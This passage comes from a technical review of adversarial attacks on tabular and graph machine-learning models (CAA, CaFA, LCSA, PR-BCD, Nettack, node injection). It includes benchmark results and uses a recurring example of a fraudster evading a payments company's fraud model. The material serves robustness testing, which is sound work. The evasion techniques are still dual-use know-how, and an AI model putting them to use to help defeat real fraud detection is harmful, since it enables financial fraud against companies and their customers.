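The repair only handles equations, so other rules, such as the one about hostnames, still rely on the penalty. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD without the repair and found that it made a difference on only one of four datasets, a loan dataset with several nonlinear rules. On that dataset, the attack cut the accuracy of one network, TabNet, to 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it. The adaptive step size helped in more cases.

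CAPGD fails on some records, and CAA passes these to MOEVA, an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. MOEVA starts with many altered copies of a record, then combines and mutates them to produce 100 new ones in each generation. It keeps those that best fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. In the standard setting, it runs for 100 generations.

The table below gives results for TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. Adversarial accuracy is the share of records that the model still gets right after the attack. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure. Times are the total seconds for each test.

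| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | CPGD | CAPGD (time) | MOEVA (time) | CAA (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 93.4% | 88.5% | 19.3% (8) | 17.5% (165) | 11.0% (58) |
| Loans (LCLD) | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% (4) | 0.8% (68) | 0.4% (23) |
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% (7) | 0.0% (157) | 0.0% (182) |
| Intensive care patients (WiDS) | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% (5) | 13.9% (77) | 5.3% (25) |

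On the botnet data, which has 360 rules and 756 columns, CAPGD found no successful attacks against any of the five networks tested, but MOEVA broke TabNet completely. This is good evidence that a failed gradient attack can make a vulnerable model look safe, so a company that tests only with gradient attacks could be badly misled.

MOEVA can also make a model look more robust than it is if the search stops too early. On the same botnet data, the accuracy of a network called VIME fell from 40.8% after 100 generations to 0% after 1,000. Two other networks stayed at 95.3% throughout, which may mean they are robust or that the search was still too weak.

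Raising an attack's budget can show whether it misses successful attacks. Any change allowed within a distance of 1 is also allowed within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack can't do worse with the larger budget. But when Simonetto and colleagues raised CAA's budget from 1 to 5 on the loan data, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, so CAA must have missed many successful attacks at the larger budget.

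The main tests used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, which is too small to swap any category if the distance includes unscaled one-hot columns. CAA's main practical weakness is that someone has to write all the rules, which is feasible for the 10 relationships between columns in the loan data but much harder for the 360 in the botnet data.

### CaFA: mining the rules from data

CaFA avoids this work by mining denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values. It looks for a record that fools the model and satisfies the mined constraints, with only a few small changes from the original. It has three stages.

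CaFA uses the FastADC algorithm to mine the training data for soft constraints, tolerating violation rates of up to 1%. Each constraint compares two records, so checking one altered customer against 5,000 constraints and 40,000 real customers would take 200 million comparisons. To reduce this number, CaFA ranks the constraints and, in its standard setting, keeps the best 5,000, each with a single real record for comparison.

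TabPGD, a version of PGD, scales its steps to the range of each column and limits numerical changes to a thirtieth of that range. With incomes from €0 to €10,000, the limit is about €333. For each category, TabPGD keeps a running total of the gradients from every round and switches to the category with the highest total. This solves the rounding problem, since small gradients can add up over many rounds while the record always holds a real category. An optional extension reruns the attack and freezes the least useful column each time, so the final record differs from the original in fewer columns.

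If the altered record still breaks a mined constraint, CaFA corrects it in a step called projection. This step uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. For example, if TabPGD has changed a customer's country but not the currency, the solver can change the currency to match. CaFA lets the solver change as few columns as possible, because every extra change might restore the correct prediction.

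Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing pages, bank customers and census records. When the models were ordinary neural networks, CaFA produced more records that were both successful and valid than earlier attacks did on all three datasets, and it typically changed 15–30% of the columns. On the bank data, about 30% of its attacks both fooled the model and satisfied the 5,000 constraints, compared with about 78% under a much weaker set of constraints. CaFA took roughly as long per record as PGD, although the solver was a bottleneck.

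It is unclear which of the two bank figures is more accurate. CaFA's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on which constraints it mines.

### LCSA: letting one change cause others

CaFA changes a record and then fixes the resulting inconsistencies, while LCSA tries to avoid creating them. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that dependencies between columns often run in one direction. For example, income determines a tax bracket, but changing the bracket on a form doesn't change the income.

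LCSA first learns a structural causal model from clean data. The model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each column to the columns that depend on it, and a small neural network that predicts each column from the columns it depends on. LCSA learns several such models from different samples of the data and averages their predictions.

The attack then changes column $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(f_j^{(m)}(\tilde{x}_{\text{parents}}) - f_j^{(m)}(x_{\text{parents}})\Big),$$

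where $M$ is the number of learned models, $f_j^{(m)}$ is the prediction of model $m$ for column $j$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered record. The sum is what Zhou and colleagues call the ripple: the change to be expected in column $j$ because its parents have changed. The attacker controls $\nu_j$, which is a further change to the column itself.

Suppose employment status is the only parent of income, and the learned models predict €1,200 a month for unemployed customers and €2,800 for employed ones. If the attack changes a customer from unemployed to employed, the customer's income automatically rises by €1,600. The attacker can then use $\nu_j$ to adjust it slightly. This dependence also helps the search, because employment status can receive a useful gradient through income even if it has almost no direct effect on the loss.

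LCSA maximises the classification loss subject to a limit $\gamma$ on how much less likely the altered record is than the original under the learned model. It ignores this limit in the early rounds, then adds a penalty that grows while the record exceeds it. As in the worked example, the attack represents each categorical value as probabilities over the possible categories, and it picks the most probable category at the end. It then discards any record that exceeds the limit or does not fool the classifier.

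Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA on the four datasets from the CAA tests and one malware dataset. Across five networks and two distance measures, LCSA reduced accuracy the most in 45 of 50 comparisons. On phishing addresses, it cut the TabTransformer network's accuracy from 93.6% to 2.1%, while CAPGD cut it to 11.3% and MOEVA to 54.1%. LCSA has to learn the graph only once, after which it runs about as fast as other gradient attacks.

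The comparison probably favours LCSA, because every attack had to stay within the likelihood limit that LCSA had learned. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, which had no such limit, MOEVA cut the same network's accuracy to 18.2%. The distance budget may also have constrained LCSA less than the other attacks. In the projection step that Zhou and colleagues describe, the budget limits numerical columns, while categorical columns only have to remain valid probabilities. This would give LCSA an advantage if swapping a category counts towards the other attacks' budgets but not its own.

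A test with a separate anomaly detector is more convincing. The detector flagged 19.4% of LCSA's successful records on the phishing data, compared with 32.7% for CaFA, 38.3% for MOEVA and 61.4% for CAPGD. LCSA had the lowest detection rate on all five datasets, though the detector flagged 52.9% of its records on the botnet data.

The ripple is also a poor model of fraud because it describes what would happen if a customer really found a job, and a fraudster who forges an employment contract doesn't start receiving a salary. He would have to forge the income as well, and he might have no way to alter other columns that depend on it. LCSA's formal constraints don't include a list of fixed columns, so the company would need to add one.

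### Attacking models without gradients

The gradient methods above cannot directly attack tree ensembles such as XGBoost and LightGBM, which many companies use. These models combine the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests such as "is the income above €2,500?". Raising an income from €2,300 to €2,400 does not change the result of this test, so the gradient is 0. Raising it from €2,499 to €2,501 can change the prediction abruptly.

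MOEVA can, because it needs only the probabilities that the model outputs. With 100 new records in each of 100 generations, it makes about 10,000 queries for every record it attacks. A company testing its own model can make that many queries, but the company's black-box fraudster, who sees no probabilities and has only five attempts, couldn't run MOEVA against the live system. Another search method, BF\*, divides each numerical column into bins and explores combinations of values. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, it was much slower than CAA, taking 10,472 seconds to attack TabNet on the hospital data, compared with 25 seconds for CAA.

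The fraudster's other option is to attack a neural network as a surrogate and transfer the resulting record to the real model. Zhou and colleagues attacked TabNet on the phishing data and gave the altered records to two tree ensembles:

| Attack on TabNet | XGBoost accuracy | LightGBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| CaFA | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| CAPGD | 51.2% | 64.5% |
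| MOEVA | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| LCSA | 32.4% | 35.1% |

They suggest that trees learn combinations of values, so an attack that changes related columns together is more likely to reach a region the trees associate with the other class. This is plausible, but the test covers only one dataset and one surrogate. It also doesn't show how well MOEVA would do if it searched against the trees directly.

Attacks are usually weaker when transferred to another model. On the phishing data, records that LCSA made for TabNet reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 25.4%, while a direct attack reduced it to 2.1%. On the botnet data, attacks barely transferred between networks. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

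### What each method needs

| Method | Rules | Clean data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | None | Enough to estimate how columns vary together | Gradients |
| CAPGD | The user writes them | Only for column ranges | Gradients |
| MOEVA | The user writes them | Only for column ranges | Output probabilities, with about 10,000 queries per record |
| CAA | The user writes them | Only for column ranges | Gradients and output probabilities |
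| CaFA | The user gives column types and ranges, and the method mines the rest | A training set | Gradients |
| LCSA | The user gives column types, and the method learns the dependencies | A training set | Gradients |

The payments company already has a list of rules, so CAA seems the best place to start if its model is a neural network. If the model is a tree ensemble, the company could run MOEVA alone. CaFA and LCSA make more sense for a company that has plenty of data but nobody who can explain what the columns mean.

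None of these methods accepts a price for each change, unlike the attacks of Kireev and colleagues. The company would have to calculate afterwards whether each successful record costs the fraudster less than €50. It could miss cheap attacks this way, because a search that ignores prices may stop at an expensive one.

### Whether to trust rules learned from data

Mined constraints can wrongly reject real records or accept impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both errors on the bank data. They first counted how many real customers in a test set satisfied every constraint. Then they altered real customers' records to break one of four known rules, such as the rule that students are single and no older than 35, and counted how many of the altered records the mined constraints rejected.

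| Constraints kept | Real records accepted | Broken records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

CaFA uses 5,000 constraints, which wrongly reject more than a tenth of real customer records and accept a quarter of the broken ones. Some of CaFA's successes will therefore be records that no customer could have, and it will miss some real attacks because a constraint wrongly forbids them. An attacker's true success rate on the bank data could be higher or lower than the 30% reported.

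Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages that their model had detected and tried to edit each one by hand to match the record that an attack had produced. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the pages. In one case, they added a character to the address, removed a digit from it and inserted an email function that never ran. The page looked the same, and the model missed it. The mined constraints didn't help, as records were at least as easy to build without them, when CaFA simply changed as few columns as possible. The mining had found crude rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones about how different proportions of links relate to each other.

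Changing only a few columns is an easy precaution, since a record that differs from a real one in two places has fewer chances to break a rule. The mined constraints may be more useful as suggestions for a person to check. A fraud investigator could quickly approve a rule that links country and currency, and reject one that was mined only because the training data contained no Swiss pensioners.

Causal graphs are harder to learn than constraints. Income and spending can rise together whether income affects spending or a third column affects both, so data alone often can't show which way an arrow points. Zhou and colleagues tested LCSA with incorrect graphs, using artificial datasets with four numerical columns and known equations. In one dataset, the first column determines the second and third, and the third determines the fourth. When the researchers reversed arrows at random, the model's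 accuracy under attack stayed below 35%.

Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that LCSA doesn't need a perfect graph holds if the only aim is to fool the model. However, when LCSA used a wrong graph, the altered records no longer satisfied the real equations, and their average error was 9.2. The error was 0.08 when LCSA used the graph it had learned from the data, and about 2 for CAPGD, which uses no graph. A wrong graph can therefore produce less realistic records than no graph, and the attack's success rate is a poor indicator of this problem.

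The company would need to check the arrows separately. Its customer table has four columns, so an investigator could check all six pairs in an afternoon. The hospital data has 186 columns and 17,205 pairs.

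## Generating attacks that rewire large graphs

The number of pairs also makes large graphs hard to attack. A payments company with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, and an attacker could add a transfer between any two accounts that have never dealt with each other. PGD would need a variable for every pair.

An adjacency matrix that uses 4 bytes per pair of nodes soon becomes too large for any computer as the graph grows, so large graphs are usually stored in sparse form, as a list of edges. Geisler and colleagues report the dense and sparse sizes of the graphs they attacked. PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and Papers100M consist of papers linked by citations, and Products consists of goods linked when customers buy them together.

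| Graph | Nodes | Every pair (dense) | Existing edges only (sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix, because computing a gradient requires storing many intermediate results. PGD therefore takes about 20 GB on PubMed and would take about 1 TB on ogbn-arxiv. The graphics cards in these experiments had 11 GB or 32 GB.

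### Gradients for edges that do not exist

An attacker can't work from the sparse list alone, because it leaves out every edge he might add. In the earlier example, account A's value is an average over A and its neighbours. D is not a neighbour, so its score does not appear in the formula, and the attacker can't compute a gradient for adding an edge between A and D.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, solve this by giving every pair of nodes a coefficient $\alpha$, which is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions stay the same, but the formula now has a term for every possible edge. If a stranger to A has a risk score of $s$, A's value becomes

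$$h_A(\alpha) = \frac{0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 + \alpha s}{3 + \alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is A's current value, 0.6, and the derivative is $(s - 0.6)/3$. D's score is 0, so the derivative is −0.2, which correctly suggests that a transfer to D would help the fraudster. The real effect is smaller, since adding the whole edge lowers A's value by 0.15, to 0.45. The two differ because the derivative describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of an edge, while a transfer can only add a whole one.

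In this example the gradient still ranks the candidates correctly, but it may not in a real network. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual change in the loss and found that the two often disagreed and sometimes had opposite signs.

### PR-BCD: searching one block of pairs at a time

Geisler and colleagues' attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), avoids the dense matrix by working on only a small random block of node pairs at a time. It gives each pair in the block a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the attack will eventually flip that pair. Flipping a pair adds an edge between the two nodes or removes the existing one.

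Take a budget of two edges and, to keep the arithmetic short, a block of four pairs. (Real blocks contain millions.)

1. The attack draws the four pairs at random and gives them weights close to 0.
2. It runs the GNN on a graph with fractional edges. A pair with a weight of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of an edge if the two nodes had no edge before, and as 0.7 of an edge if they had one.
3. It computes the gradient of the attack loss for these four weights only, and moves them in the harmful direction. Suppose that after some rounds they reach 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.
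4. It projects the weights back onto the budget. No weight may exceed 1, and together they may add up to at most 2, so that the expected number of flipped edges stays within the budget. The attack subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from every weight and then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Here $\lambda = 0.2$ works and gives 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.
5. It replaces every pair whose weight is 0 with a new random pair. If more than half the block still has positive weights, it also replaces the weakest of these, until half the block is new. Here it keeps the first two pairs and replaces the third and fourth.
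6. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes the weights with smaller and smaller steps. It then goes back to whichever round had the highest loss.
7. Finally, it turns the weights into whole edges. It first tries the two pairs with the largest weights, then makes several random draws in which each pair's weight is its chance of inclusion. If the final weights were 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, a draw would include the first three pairs 21% of the time, which is over budget, so the attack would discard it.

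In symbols, one round updates the weights $p$ of the current block by

$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p + \eta\,\nabla_p L - \lambda\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is 0 if the weights are already within budget. Dense PGD on graphs, which came earlier, is the special case in which the block contains every pair.

The memory for the weights now depends on the block size, not the number of possible edges. On ogbn-arxiv, the attack needed 4.3 GB with blocks of 10 million pairs. The GNN must also fit in memory, which became the main limit on Products, where just training a three-layer network took almost 30 GB.

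GR-BCD, a greedy variant, divides the budget evenly between the rounds. In each round it draws a block, computes the gradient and immediately flips the most promising pairs. With a budget of 1,000 edges over 500 rounds, it flips two pairs per round. GR-BCD is simpler than PR-BCD, with no weights to maintain, and its block can be smaller than the total budget, which PR-BCD does not allow. But it rarely reverses a bad choice.

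The choice between the greedy attack, GR-BCD, and PR-BCD makes little difference against an ordinary GNN. Geisler and colleagues let each attack change 10% of the edges in Cora ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers. A standard graph convolutional network (GCN) was left with 61.9% accuracy under GR-BCD and 63.5% under PR-BCD. With Soft Median, a defence that limits the influence of unusual neighbours, accuracy was 74.9% under GR-BCD and 69.0% under PR-BCD. A company that tested a defended model only with the greedy attack would therefore overestimate its robustness.

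### Why a small sample of pairs is enough

PR-BCD never sees most of the possible edges. An undirected graph with the 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv has about 14.3 billion pairs. When Geisler and colleagues studied the effect of block size, they drew new pairs for 50 rounds. With blocks of 10 million, the first block and 50 replacements come to 510 million pairs, or

$$\frac{51 \times 10{,}000{,}000}{169{,}343 \times 169{,}342 / 2} \approx 3.6\%.$$

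This is a maximum, because the attack keeps some pairs from one round to the next and sometimes draws the same pair twice. The main experiments drew new pairs for about 400 rounds, which raises the maximum to 28%.

The attack still works because it only needs good edges, not the best ones. Each block of 10 million pairs contains about 118 possible new partners for the average paper, and 51 blocks contain up to 6,000. If one partner in a hundred would change the model's prediction for that paper, the first block has a 69% chance of including at least one, and 51 blocks almost certainly include one. PR-BCD also keeps the useful pairs it finds, so its collection improves over time, whereas a purely random search would have to find all the good edges in the same draw.

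The sample becomes too small when harmful edges are rare. If only one partner in 10,000 would work, a sample of 6,000 candidates would include no working partner about 55% of the time. The same block also provides fewer candidates per account in a larger graph. With the payments company's million accounts, each account would get only 20 candidate partners.

The experiments fit this explanation. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, small blocks made the attack noticeably weaker, though running more rounds helped. A company that can't afford larger blocks can therefore use more time instead. It should also draw only pairs that its rules allow, since any forbidden transfer in the block is a wasted candidate. (A real payment graph, in which two accounts can share many transfers, needs further changes to the method.)

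### Why cross-entropy wastes a shared budget

Cross-entropy, the usual attack loss, is badly suited to global attacks, in which many nodes share one budget. Because it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, it keeps growing as $p$ approaches 0, even after the model misclassifies the node. An attack can therefore raise the average loss by further lowering $p$ for nodes that are already misclassified.

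Geisler and colleagues noticed this when the loss kept rising during their attacks while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level, even though the loss kept rising.

The classification margin shows where the budget should go. It is the probability of the true class minus that of the strongest wrong class:

$$\psi = p_{\text{true}} - \max_{c \ne \text{true}} p_c.$$

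A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a margin just above 0 means a small perturbation could change it. The raw margin $m$ is the same difference taken between the raw scores $z$, which the model then converts to probabilities.

Geisler and colleagues propose two replacements for cross-entropy. Masked cross-entropy averages $-\log p$ over only the correctly classified nodes. The tanh margin, $\tanh(-m)$, is steepest at the decision boundary and levels off for nodes far from it on either side. They also test the Carlini-Wagner loss, a common choice for images, which ignores misclassified nodes and treats all correctly classified nodes alike.

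Suppose the company's model sorts five accounts into two classes. The last four columns show how fast each loss grows as an account's raw margin falls, and so how strongly the attack concentrates on that account.

| Account | Raw margin | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −3.0 | Wrong | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Q | −0.5 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
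| R | 0.2 | Right | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| S | 1.0 | Right | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| T | 4.0 | Right | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

(The averages would divide these numbers by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

An attacker has two edges, each of which lowers one account's margin by 1.2, and always targets the account with the highest number. With cross-entropy, he uses both edges on P, which the model had already misclassified, so the model still gets three of the five accounts right. With masked cross-entropy, he flips the predictions for R and then S, leaving only one correct. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives him no reason to prefer R to T, and using both edges on T would not change its prediction.

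The tanh margin does slightly worse than masked cross-entropy here. After the attacker lowers R's margin to −1.0, Q has the highest number, even though it is already misclassified.

With masked cross-entropy, the projection step in PGD and PR-BCD can undo a successful attack on a node. Suppose the edge that attacks node R has a weight of 0.20, which puts R's margin at $0.2 - 1.2 \times 0.20 = -0.04$. R is now misclassified, so masked cross-entropy stops increasing this edge's weight. But other edges still gain weight, and the projection subtracts the same amount from every weight to stay within the budget. If it subtracts 0.05, R's margin rises to 0.02 and the prediction is correct again. R can switch back and forth for the rest of the attack. The tanh margin avoids this because it keeps pushing R until its margin is well below zero.

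The results on Cora ML follow this pattern. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN after attacks that changed 10% of the edges, compared with 82.7% before the attacks.

| Attack loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

The loss has to suit the search method. Replacing cross-entropy with its masked version doubled the damage from the greedy attack but did not help with PGD.

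Geisler and colleagues also prove that attacking correctly classified nodes in order of margin, smallest first, changes the most predictions possible. The proof relies on the fact that replacing a target with one that needs fewer edge changes can never reduce the number of successes. It assumes that the nodes don't influence one another and that the number of edge changes needed to alter a prediction depends only on its margin. Neither is quite true, since an undirected edge affects the nodes at both ends. But the second assumption held well for the easiest targets on Cora ML, where one edge was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins.

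With a large budget, starting with the easy targets matters less. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that gives more weight to confident predictions was slightly stronger than the tanh margin when the attacker could change more than 7.5% of the edges. A tester with enough time could run the attack with several losses and keep the most damaging result.

### The first attacks on millions of nodes

When Geisler and colleagues published these methods in 2021, most robustness studies used graphs no larger than PubMed. They first checked that sampling did not weaken the attack. With a budget of 10% on Cora ML, PR-BCD cut the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for dense PGD. They then attacked Products, which has more than 100 times as many nodes as PubMed.

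On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed the accuracy of a standard GNN below 60%, about the same as that of a neural network that ignores the graph and classifies each product separately. The average product has around 50 neighbours, so the attack removed the whole advantage of using the graph by changing about one link per product.

This was good evidence that a graph's size doesn't protect a GNN, but it describes a worst case. The attacker knew the model, the entire graph and the correct labels, and added or removed more than a million edges. A fraudster is unlikely to manage this against a payments company. However, the search was approximate, so a better one might have needed to change fewer edges.

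### Nettack: exact scores from a simpler model

A fraudster is more likely to want to change one particular prediction. This makes the attack easier, because he doesn't have to divide his budget between targets and can use the plain margin as his loss. He can also concentrate on the part of the graph around his own account.

Nettack avoids the problem of misleading gradients by computing the exact effect of each change, though on a simplified model. A GCN with two layers computes

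$$Z = \text{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A} X W_1)\,W_2\big).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from each node to itself and each entry then divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of edges at nodes $i$ and $j$. Nettack's surrogate leaves out the nonlinear function $\sigma$, so the two weight matrices combine into a single matrix $W$ and the raw scores become $\hat{A}^2 X W$.

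This means that testing each candidate edge takes little compute. The product $XW$ doesn't depend on the edges, so Nettack computes it once. For each edge, it updates only the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$, using a formula from Zügner and colleagues that takes constant time per entry. Nettack scores every permitted edge by how far changing it would lower the target's margin, then makes the best change. It repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. It scores changes to features in the same way, and their gradient is exact because the surrogate is linear in $X$.

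Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on 40 papers at a time, retraining the model after each attack. The table shows how many of the targets a GCN classified correctly. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs. The random attack connects each target to nodes of other classes.

| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges | 61% | 60% | 36% |
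| Gradient | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack through neighbours only | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Nettack also worked with only the 10% of the graph nearest to the target. This matters for fraud, because no fraudster sees the company's whole transfer table. Attacking only through neighbours was much harder and needed about 75% of the graph.

Nettack's success rates were very high, but it had a large budget: as many changes as the target node had neighbours, plus two. In the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, adding that many edges to the other class changed the node's most likely class 99% of the time. In some of Nettack's successes, the model may therefore have been right to change its prediction.

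Nettack also becomes slow on large graphs. In each round it may have to score an edge from the attacker's account to every other account, and each score involves the accounts within two steps of the target. If A has paid a shop with 10,000 customers even once, they are all within two steps of A. With a million candidate edges, choosing one edge to add could take around 10 billion updates.

### Searching a smaller part of the graph

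SGA, a later attack by Li and colleagues, uses almost the same linear surrogate but restricts the search to a subgraph. It considers removing edges near the target and adding edges to only a few nodes, chosen using gradients, from the class that the model ranks second for the target. If the company's model ranks "fraudster" as the most likely class for account A and "student" as the next, SGA would link A to students' accounts.

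Geisler and colleagues compared SGA with a local version of PR-BCD, which considers only pairs that include the target and attacks the model directly, without a surrogate. The budget was a quarter of the target's edges. On ogbn-arxiv, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify the target 92% of the time, compared with 58% for SGA. When they attacked the linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate, the gap narrowed, with rates of 91% for PR-BCD and 83% for SGA. So most of SGA's disadvantage probably came from the surrogate, and the rest from its restricted search. On Cora ML, the two attacks were nearly level, at 38% and 36%.

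Using a subgraph may not save much memory, because one shop with many customers can bring a large part of the graph within a few steps of the target. On Products, SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB for a model with three rounds of message passing, and typically more than 32 GB for one with four.

Dai and colleagues reduce the search differently with RL-S2V, an attack that learns by trial and error. It chooses an edge by picking one end and then the other. In a graph with a million accounts, this means two choices from a million options each instead of one choice from 500 billion. A GNN estimates how promising each option is. During training, the attack receives a reward of 1 if the altered graph fools the model and −1 if it doesn't, so it needs only the model's predicted labels.

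RL-S2V was tested on one day of transactions from an online shopping business. The graph had 2.4 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million edges, and the model under attack classified transactions as normal or abnormal. The attacker could delete a single edge within two steps of the target.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Accuracy on 812 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.67% |
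| Random deletion | Nothing | 87.44% |
| Gradient | The whole model | 86.33% |
| Genetic search | Output probabilities | 85.96% |
| RL-S2V | Predicted labels | 85.43% |
| Every possible deletion | Predicted labels | 85.22% |

RL-S2V came within about two cases of the best possible result, and it beat the gradient attack although it used far less information about the model. After training, it could attack new targets without querying the model. On a second set of 800 cases, it reduced accuracy from 91.88% to 89.10%; the best possible attack would have reduced it to 88.88%.

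Few edges lie within two steps of most nodes, so the search was small even though the graph was large, and the researchers could try every deletion. The payments company could do something similar for a fraudster who makes one new transfer. A million trial runs, one for each recipient, would show whether any single transfer removes A's flag. But the company's specification allows two new contacts a month, and there are about 500 billion possible pairs, so it would need an approximate attack to search them.

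### PPRGo: attacking one node among 111 million

On the largest graphs, even running an ordinary GNN is difficult, since each round of message passing brings in more neighbours. PPRGo, a model designed for such graphs, replaces these rounds with a single average weighted by personalised PageRank. The weights for node A are based on a random walk that starts at A. At each step, the walker returns to A with probability $r$ and otherwise follows a random edge. The weight $\Pi_{Au}$ is the long-run share of time that the walker spends at node $u$.

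Let $r$ be 0.5, let A link only to B, and let B and D link only to themselves. A's weights are then 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for B. If the attacker adds a link from A to D, the walker's moves from A are split equally between B and D, and the weights become 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for D.

In general, calculating these weights means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every node, which is hopeless to repeat for every candidate edge. But new links from A change only one row of the matrix. The Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra, then gives A's new weights directly from the old ones:

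$$\tilde{\Pi}_{A} = \Pi_{A} + \frac{(1-r)\,\Pi_{AA}\; d\,\Pi}{r - (1-r)\, d\,\Pi_{:A}}.$$

Here $\Pi_A$ is A's row of weights, $\Pi_{:A}$ is the column of weights that all nodes give to A, and $d$ is the change in the walker's chances of going from A to each node. In the example, $d$ is −0.5 for B and 0.5 for D, and the fraction comes to −0.25 for B and 0.25 for D, as it should.

The formula is differentiable, so PR-BCD can use it to compute gradients for fractional links. PPRGo also stores only the largest weights for each node, so the resources needed don't depend on the size of the graph. The main restriction is that the attacker can change only the target's own links, so he can't hijack C and rewire C's transfers instead.

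Geisler and colleagues used this attack on Papers100M, a graph of 111 million papers. In each of 30 rounds, they drew a block of 2,500 possible partners, so each attack considered at most 75,000 partners, less than 0.1% of the papers in the graph. Each attack used under 3 GB of memory and took about seven minutes. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, around 90% of the attacks succeeded. Since such a small sample contained enough harmful links, they must be very common in this graph.

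### Results with a single edge

More recent tests show a smaller gap between these attacks. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, let each attack change just one edge and measured how often it fooled a carefully tuned GCN. All the attacks, including PR-BCD, used a surrogate. The first two columns of results are for a fixed model, and the last two for one retrained on the altered graph.

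| Attack | Cora, fixed | Citeseer, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 29.3% | 25.2% |

PR-BCD still outperforms Nettack when the model is fixed, but Nettack, the oldest of the three attacks, does slightly better after the model is retrained. When limited to one edge, every attack failed on more than 60% of its targets, so the near-total success in the earlier tests depended heavily on their larger budgets.

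## Generating attacks that add fake nodes

The rewiring attacks of the last section, such as PR-BCD, could add or remove an edge between almost any two nodes. A fraudster can't create a payment between two accounts he doesn't control or delete a transfer from the company's database, but he can open new accounts and send money from them. Similarly, a shop owner can post fake reviews but can't edit genuine ones. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a citation network, where changing the references of a published paper is hard but publishing a fake paper is relatively easy.

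Attacks of this kind are called node injection. They add nodes and leave the existing nodes and edges alone.

### Choosing the nodes, their features and their links

The attacker makes three choices: how many nodes to add, what features they have and where they link. If $A$ is the original adjacency matrix and $X$ the original features, the altered graph is

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & V \\ V^{\top} & A_I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}.$$

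$V$ holds the links between old and new nodes, $A_I$ the links among the new nodes, and $X_I$ the new nodes' features. The attacker tries to make the model misclassify as many targets as possible, but can add at most $b$ nodes with at most $d$ links each and must keep every feature within a set range.

Account A has a value of 0.6 and loses its flag if that value falls below 0.5. If the fraudster opens one new account with a risk score of $s$ and sends €1 from it to A, A's value becomes $(1.8 + s)/4$. This removes the flag if $s$ is below 0.2, so he needs a customer record that looks fairly safe. If A had 200 contacts and the same value of 0.6, he would need 41 new accounts, even if each had a score of 0.

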